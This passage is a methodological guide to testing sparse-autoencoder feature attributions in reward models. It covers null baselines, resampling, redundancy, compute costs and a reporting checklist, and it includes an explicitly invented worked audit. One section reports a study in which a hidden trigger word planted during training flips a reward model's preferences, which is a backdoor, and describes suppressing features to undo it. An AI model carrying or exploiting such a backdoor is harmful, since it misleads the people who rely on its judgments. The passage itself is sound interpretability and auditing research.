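With enough data, a trivial effect becomes significant. Suppose a feature adds 0.01 to an average reward margin of 1.5, and its contribution varies across pairs with a standard deviation of 0.5. Over n independent pairs, its score in standard deviations is

z = 0.01 × √n / 0.5

The feature's expected test statistic is 0.6 for 1,000 pairs and 6.3 for 100,000. It reaches 4.52, the threshold for the whole dictionary, at about 51,000 pairs. But removing the feature from a pair with the average margin would lower the predicted probability that a judge prefers the chosen response only from 81.8% to 81.6%.

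A report should give each feature's excess over the null, in units of reward, along with the p-value. If politeness adds 0.30 to the margin, and shuffles that keep the preference for length give 0.22 on average, the excess is 0.08. The report should emphasize this figure over the 0.30 because it is the amount that length does not explain.

The researcher should compute a confidence interval for the excess by resampling prompts. Each round draws prompts at random with replacement, keeps all the pairs for each drawn prompt, and recomputes the excess. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. If a feature was chosen by its rank, the interval should be computed on pairs that weren't used to choose it.

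When a prompt has several pairs, resampling single pairs would make the interval too narrow. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen illustrate this with 96 answers, 12 to each of eight prompts, of which 87.5% contained a disclaimer such as "as an AI". Treating the answers as independent gives an interval of 79% to 93%, while resampling prompts gives 77% to 97%. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, found the same mistake of treating related observations as independent in 12% of the papers in one issue of a leading neuroscience journal, and suspected it in another 36%.

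Small datasets have the opposite problem. With 1,000 pairs and the same standard deviation of 0.5, a feature must add about 0.085 to the margin to have an 80% chance of passing the threshold for the whole dictionary. A feature chosen in advance and given a one-sided 5% test needs to add only about 0.039. An auditor who searches 16,384 features on 1,000 pairs and finds nothing significant therefore can't rule out a feature that supplies 5% of the average margin.

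## Reaching a verdict from several null comparisons

A feature can beat one null baseline and fail against another, and whether the failure matters depends on the claim. For example, a feature that is equally active on chosen and rejected responses will not beat a baseline that shuffles the preference labels, but this doesn't count against a claim that its direction is close to the reward head's.

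### Which nulls each claim has to beat

The table below is a proposal based on reasoning about how each score is calculated. Researchers have not agreed on a standard. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists missing baselines and cherry-picked examples among the field's persistent problems and calls for shared evaluation protocols.

| Claim | Must beat | Helpful | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | Preference labels shuffled among pairs with similar length gaps, because chance or length could produce the difference | Base model, because the difference may predate preference training; frozen-encoder SAEs, because arbitrary activation patterns may separate the responses as well | Random heads and random directions, because the score uses neither |
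| Alignment | Random directions with the covariance of the hidden states, because any high-variance direction can lie close to the head | Heads retrained on shuffled preferences, because they show whether the alignment depends on human choices | Shuffled test labels, because the cosine uses only weights and never changes |
| Contribution | The same label shuffle as for difference, because chance or length could produce the activation difference; random heads, because the coefficient could be large by chance | Frozen SAEs, because an arbitrary dictionary may give equally large shares; base model, because the share may predate preference training | Random directions with the real activations, because they repeat the test with random heads |
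| Removal | Removal of other features with similar activity and a similar edit size, because any removal disturbs the model | Removal along random directions, because it shows how sensitive the model is to edits in general | Untrained and base models, because the claim concerns this model, wherever the effect came from |
| Label | Descriptions swapped between features, because a vague description fits many of them | Untrained models and frozen SAEs, because their features often get good descriptions too | Random heads and shuffled preferences, because the description is not about reward |

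Claims that also name a cause must pass more comparisons. If a researcher says that preference training created or strengthened a link, the link must be stronger in the reward model than in the base model. If the researcher credits the human choices specifically, and not just further training, the link must also be stronger than in models trained on shuffled preferences.

A feature has to beat every null in its "must beat" column. This rule needs no correction for the number of nulls, because if even one of the required relations is missing, the feature beats the corresponding null at most 5% of the time, and so beats all of them at most 5% of the time. Running four nulls and reporting only the one that the feature beat raises the rate of false findings.

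### A worked audit with invented numbers

The figures in this example are invented. An auditor has a reward model, an SAE with 16,384 features, and 2,000 preference pairs, each from a different prompt. The SAE reads the hidden state two layers before the reward head, so a feature's attribution score can differ from its ablation effect. Before computing any scores on these pairs, the auditor reads the feature descriptions and picks three candidates: an apology feature, a list-format feature, and a factual-correction feature. The claim is that each feature adds to the reward margin, which averages 1.50.

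Because the auditor named the features in advance, each one needs to exceed only its own null scores. With three tests, the threshold becomes 0.05/3, or about 1.7%, and every feature that passes in the table also meets this stricter threshold. All values are in units of reward.

| | Apology | List format | Factual correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attribution score (estimated contribution to the margin)** | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
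| 95th percentile, 1,000 random heads | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| 95th percentile, 1,000 label shuffles | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 95th percentile, 1,000 label shuffles that keep the preference for length | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| 95th percentile, 99 frozen-decoder SAEs | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 95th percentile, base model | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| **Ablation effect (margin lost on removal)** | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
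| 95th percentile, removal of 99 similar features | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

A frozen SAE has no ready-made apology feature, so for each frozen SAE the auditor uses the feature whose activations on separate text best match the candidate's. There is only one base model, so the auditor gets its percentile by resampling the prompts. The auditor also refits the heads of the base model and the reward model and puts their margins on one scale, as described earlier. This does not change the reward model's three scores.

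The factual-correction feature passes every comparison. Its score is about 0.21, and the shuffles that keep the preference for length average 0.04, so length leaves about 0.17 unexplained. The auditor may write that the feature adds about 0.21 to the average margin on these pairs, that length explains little of this, and that the link is stronger than in the base model. To attribute the link to the annotators' choices, the auditor would still need models trained on shuffled preferences. The feature's name also needs a separate test, because a feature for the word "actually" might have produced the same numbers.

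The apology feature fails only the comparison with the base model. This reward model does reward apologies, and that is enough for someone deciding whether to edit it. But the auditor can't say that preference training caused this, or infer from this score that the annotators liked apologies. The reward model may have inherited the link from its base model, as reward models built on Gemma and Llama inherited different leanings towards words like "love" and "success".

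The list-format feature has the highest score of the three and fails only the shuffle that keeps the preference for length. Removing it eliminates 0.26 of the margin, so the removal claim holds and the reward model does reward lists. The shuffle result does not support the claim that the chosen responses contain more list formatting than their length would predict. This may be the most interesting of the three features for an auditor looking for biases, because the model rewards a format that people have not clearly asked for. The features in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* have a similar problem. Every high-reward text in that paper closed its reasoning block, compared with 83% of the low-reward ones, so a feature that detects closed blocks could be mistaken for one that detects good reasoning.

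### Nulls that are too weak

A random direction is often too weak a null for a direction fitted to labelled examples. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, showed this with language models. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer. In three models, this cue raised the rate of that answer by 64 to 68 percentage points. To test whether the model's later explanation of its answer still depended on which option the cue had named, Eftekharizadeh fitted a direction that encoded the option and removed it from the hidden state.

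In Llama-3.2-3B, the removal had a measurable effect on the explanation, about 0.28% of the effect of changing the cue itself. This was larger than the effect of removing a covariance-matched random direction in all three runs. But removing a direction that Eftekharizadeh fitted in the same way to scrambled cue labels reproduced 61–76% of the effect. The two edits were similar in size, so most of the effect probably did not depend on the cue's identity. A fitted concept direction in a reward model should therefore be compared with a null direction from the same fitting procedure.

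Edit size needs checking separately, even if both directions have length 1, because the hidden state may extend much further along one of them. A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed Eftekharizadeh's test when the edit replaced the cue's component instead of removing it. But the real edits were roughly three times as large as those along the scrambled direction and twelve times as large as those along the random one, which could explain the pass.

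*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) provides a mixed result from an actual reward model. It studies small changes to the text that make a reward model prefer the wrong response. The researchers suppressed the 200 SAE features whose activity rose most after such a change and counted how often the model returned to the right preference. As a control, they suppressed 200 random features of the same SAE. Without any intervention, the model preferred the wrong response in every pair.

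| Change to the text | Correct after suppressing selected features (%) | Correct after suppressing random features (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden trigger word, planted in training | 95.1 | 14.1 |
| Added sentence of praise or warning | 50.4 | 27.0 |
| Paraphrase | 35.4 | 34.8 |

The selected features clearly matter for the trigger word. For paraphrases, they appear to account for 35 points when compared with no intervention, but random features do just as well. Each row should therefore get its own verdict. Korznikov and colleagues similarly recommend reading the gap on each metric of an SAE benchmark instead of declaring one overall pass or failure.

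Even this control may be too weak. The selected features are highly active on the altered text by construction, while many randomly drawn features probably hardly fire there, so suppressing the random ones has less effect. Random features with similar activity would be a stricter control. The paper also reports only one figure per cell, without the spread across repeated draws.

### Nulls that are too strict

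Whether the length-keeping shuffle is too strict for the list-format feature depends on whether lists make responses longer. If turning prose into a list adds words, and people choose the response because of those words, then length is a mediator, a step on the path from the list to the choice. *Regression and Causality* (2020) explains that holding a mediator fixed blocks this path and biases the estimate of the total effect. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) advises against controlling for consequences of the treatment, unless the aim is to isolate its direct effect. If instead careful writers produce both more lists and longer answers, length is a confounder and the shuffle is appropriate.

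The auditor can measure how much length the list format adds by rewriting some prose responses as lists. If the rewritten versions are only 5% longer, while responses with lists in the data are 60% longer than those without, then something other than the format causes most of the length gap. If the rewriting accounts for most of the gap, the length-keeping shuffle is too strict for a claim about the total effect of lists. The report should then give the score of 0.30 as the total effect and the small excess over the shuffle as the part that does not come from added length.

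### Failures that say little

A feature can also fail because the test could not have detected its effect. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how to check this, using SAEs on two small language models. The researchers linked each feature to the next token that was most over-represented where the feature fired, and accepted the link if the token was more than four times as common there as usual. None of the 16 null features passed.

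They then removed 405 of the most strongly linked features, one at a time. For 45% of these, removal worsened prediction of the linked token significantly more than prediction of other tokens. The same was true of only 0.5% of control features with similar activity. So the links carry information, but more than half of the accepted features did not have the specific effect that their link suggests.

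To check the removal test itself, the researchers used the gradient of the linked token's score to build directions that should affect that token. In the smaller model, the test detected 90% of these directions, so a feature's failure there is informative. In the larger model, removing even these directions often had the wrong relative effect, so a failure there means little. The verdict also depends on the intervention, since 65% of features were supported when the researchers switched them on where they are normally inactive.

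For a reward model, the equivalent check is to plant a bonus of known size and see whether the test finds it. Until it does, a failed test should count as "not established" rather than as evidence that the effect is absent. Eftekharizadeh reads every failure this way. *Position* (2026), a paper on the assumptions behind causal claims in interpretability, adds that redundancy in the network can also hide an effect.

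### Features that share the credit

When two features carry the same information, both can beat every null, and the nulls cannot determine which deserves the credit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* works through a minimal example. An input X is 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1:

Y = A or B, where A = X and B = X

The output always equals X. If we delete either A or B by setting it to 0, the output is still correct. The explanations "A produces the output", "B produces the output" and "both do" therefore fit the behaviour equally well. Preferring the simplest explanation rules out "both" but leaves A and B tied, because swapping them changes nothing in the system.

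Suppose a reward model has one feature for "I'm sorry" and another for an offer of alternative help, and the later layers add a bonus of 2 if at least one is active. In the preference data, the two always occur together. Removing either feature alone leaves the reward unchanged, but removing both lowers it by 2. An auditor who removed features one at a time would conclude that neither matters. An attribution method might assign the bonus to the apology, to the offer or to both. Either feature could then beat random heads and shuffled labels, because those nulls do not test whether another feature would explain the reward equally well.

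Another kind of intervention can distinguish between the tied explanations. In the small system, setting A to 1 while X is 0 makes the real output 1. An explanation that includes only B predicts 0, so it is wrong. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the explanation that includes only A, leaving the one that includes both. In the reward model, the auditor can write some responses with an apology but no offer of help, and others with an offer but no apology. If both kinds get the full bonus, either feature is enough to earn it. If only the responses with an apology get it, the bonus should be attributed to the apology feature.

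*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the redundant paths in a large network. The auditor can start by listing the features whose activations correlate strongly with the candidate's, then removing them both separately and together. If no test separates them, the auditor should report the whole group, because picking one member would be arbitrary.

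### Costs and order of work

A feature has to beat every null in its column, so the order of the tests does not change the verdict, and it makes sense to start with those that need the least compute.

| Step | Test | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random directions or random heads | Seconds to minutes, once the hidden states are stored |
| 2 | Label shuffles, with and without keeping the preference for length | Minutes |
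| 3 | Base model with a new head | A few GPU-hours |
| 4 | Removal of the candidates and of similar features | Hours to days |
| 5 | 99 frozen SAEs | About 1,200 GPU-hours |
| 6 | Whole models trained on shuffled preferences | One full training run per draw |

The figure for frozen SAEs is based on the 12 hours that Korznikov and colleagues needed for each one on a single A100. Nadaf estimates 8 to 24 hours for an SAE on one layer of an 8-billion-parameter reward model, so 99 would take about 800 to 2,400 hours. Fewer may be enough, since the audit's 1.7% threshold needs only 59 frozen SAEs, or about 700 hours at 12 hours each. Zhang and colleagues tried only one random encoder, which could not have given a p-value below 1/2.

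Removal can take longer than expected, because similar features have to be removed too. At the speed of Nadaf's patching runs, about 28 seconds per component, 100 removals on 200 pairs would take about 156 hours. Removal is much faster with an SAE close to the reward head, since only the layers above the SAE have to run again.

In the audit, the list-format feature would have dropped out at step 2, within minutes. The apology feature would have dropped out at step 3 if the claim concerned preference training. Only the factual-correction feature could justify using the frozen SAEs, and only if the auditor wanted to claim that the learned dictionary matters. Stopping early is fine if the report includes the test that the feature failed and that test could have detected an effect of the claimed size.

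### Whether exploratory work needs nulls

Some researchers will object that they are only looking for ideas, and several of the works that call for stricter testing partly agree. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its framework because such work is meant to generate hypotheses. Nadaf recommends attribution for exploration and patching for causal claims. The disclosure rules in *Position* apply only to papers that use causal vocabulary.

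The exemption is reasonable while the list is treated only as a set of hypotheses, since requiring 99 frozen SAEs before anyone may look at a ranking would be excessive. But researchers usually publish these lists or act on them. Sun and colleagues, for example, used a ranking to choose which ten features to set to zero in working reward models. Cautious wording doesn't remove the problem, because "the feature most associated with reward" may rank first by chance.

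The quickest nulls also make exploration more efficient. Reading the top examples of 50 features can easily take an afternoon. Comparing the ranking with those from 200 random heads takes minutes and shows which features would rank highly under almost any head. A sensible rule is to explore freely on one part of the data, hold out the rest, and run the required nulls on the held-out part before publishing a claim about a named feature or editing the model.

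### A reporting checklist

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes community guidelines that set minimum practices and attach an uncertainty estimate to claims from studies that could not follow them. A report on feature-level attribution in a reward model should include at least the following.

- The claim in one sentence, with its test statistic and the expected direction of the effect.
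- Whether the researcher named the feature in advance or picked it from a ranking, and how many features the ranking covered.
- The layer, the variance that the SAE explains, and how much of the margin passes through its reconstruction error.
- Every null that the researcher ran, including those that the feature failed, with the number of draws and what each null kept and destroyed.
- The observed score, the mean and 95th percentile under each null, the p-value, and the excess in units of reward with a confidence interval.
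- For removals, the size of the real and control edits, and the smallest planted effect that the test could detect.
- Other features that could take the same credit, and any intervention that separated them.
- The evidence for the feature's description, including text on which rival descriptions make different predictions.
- Required nulls that the researcher did not run, next to the claim that depends on them.
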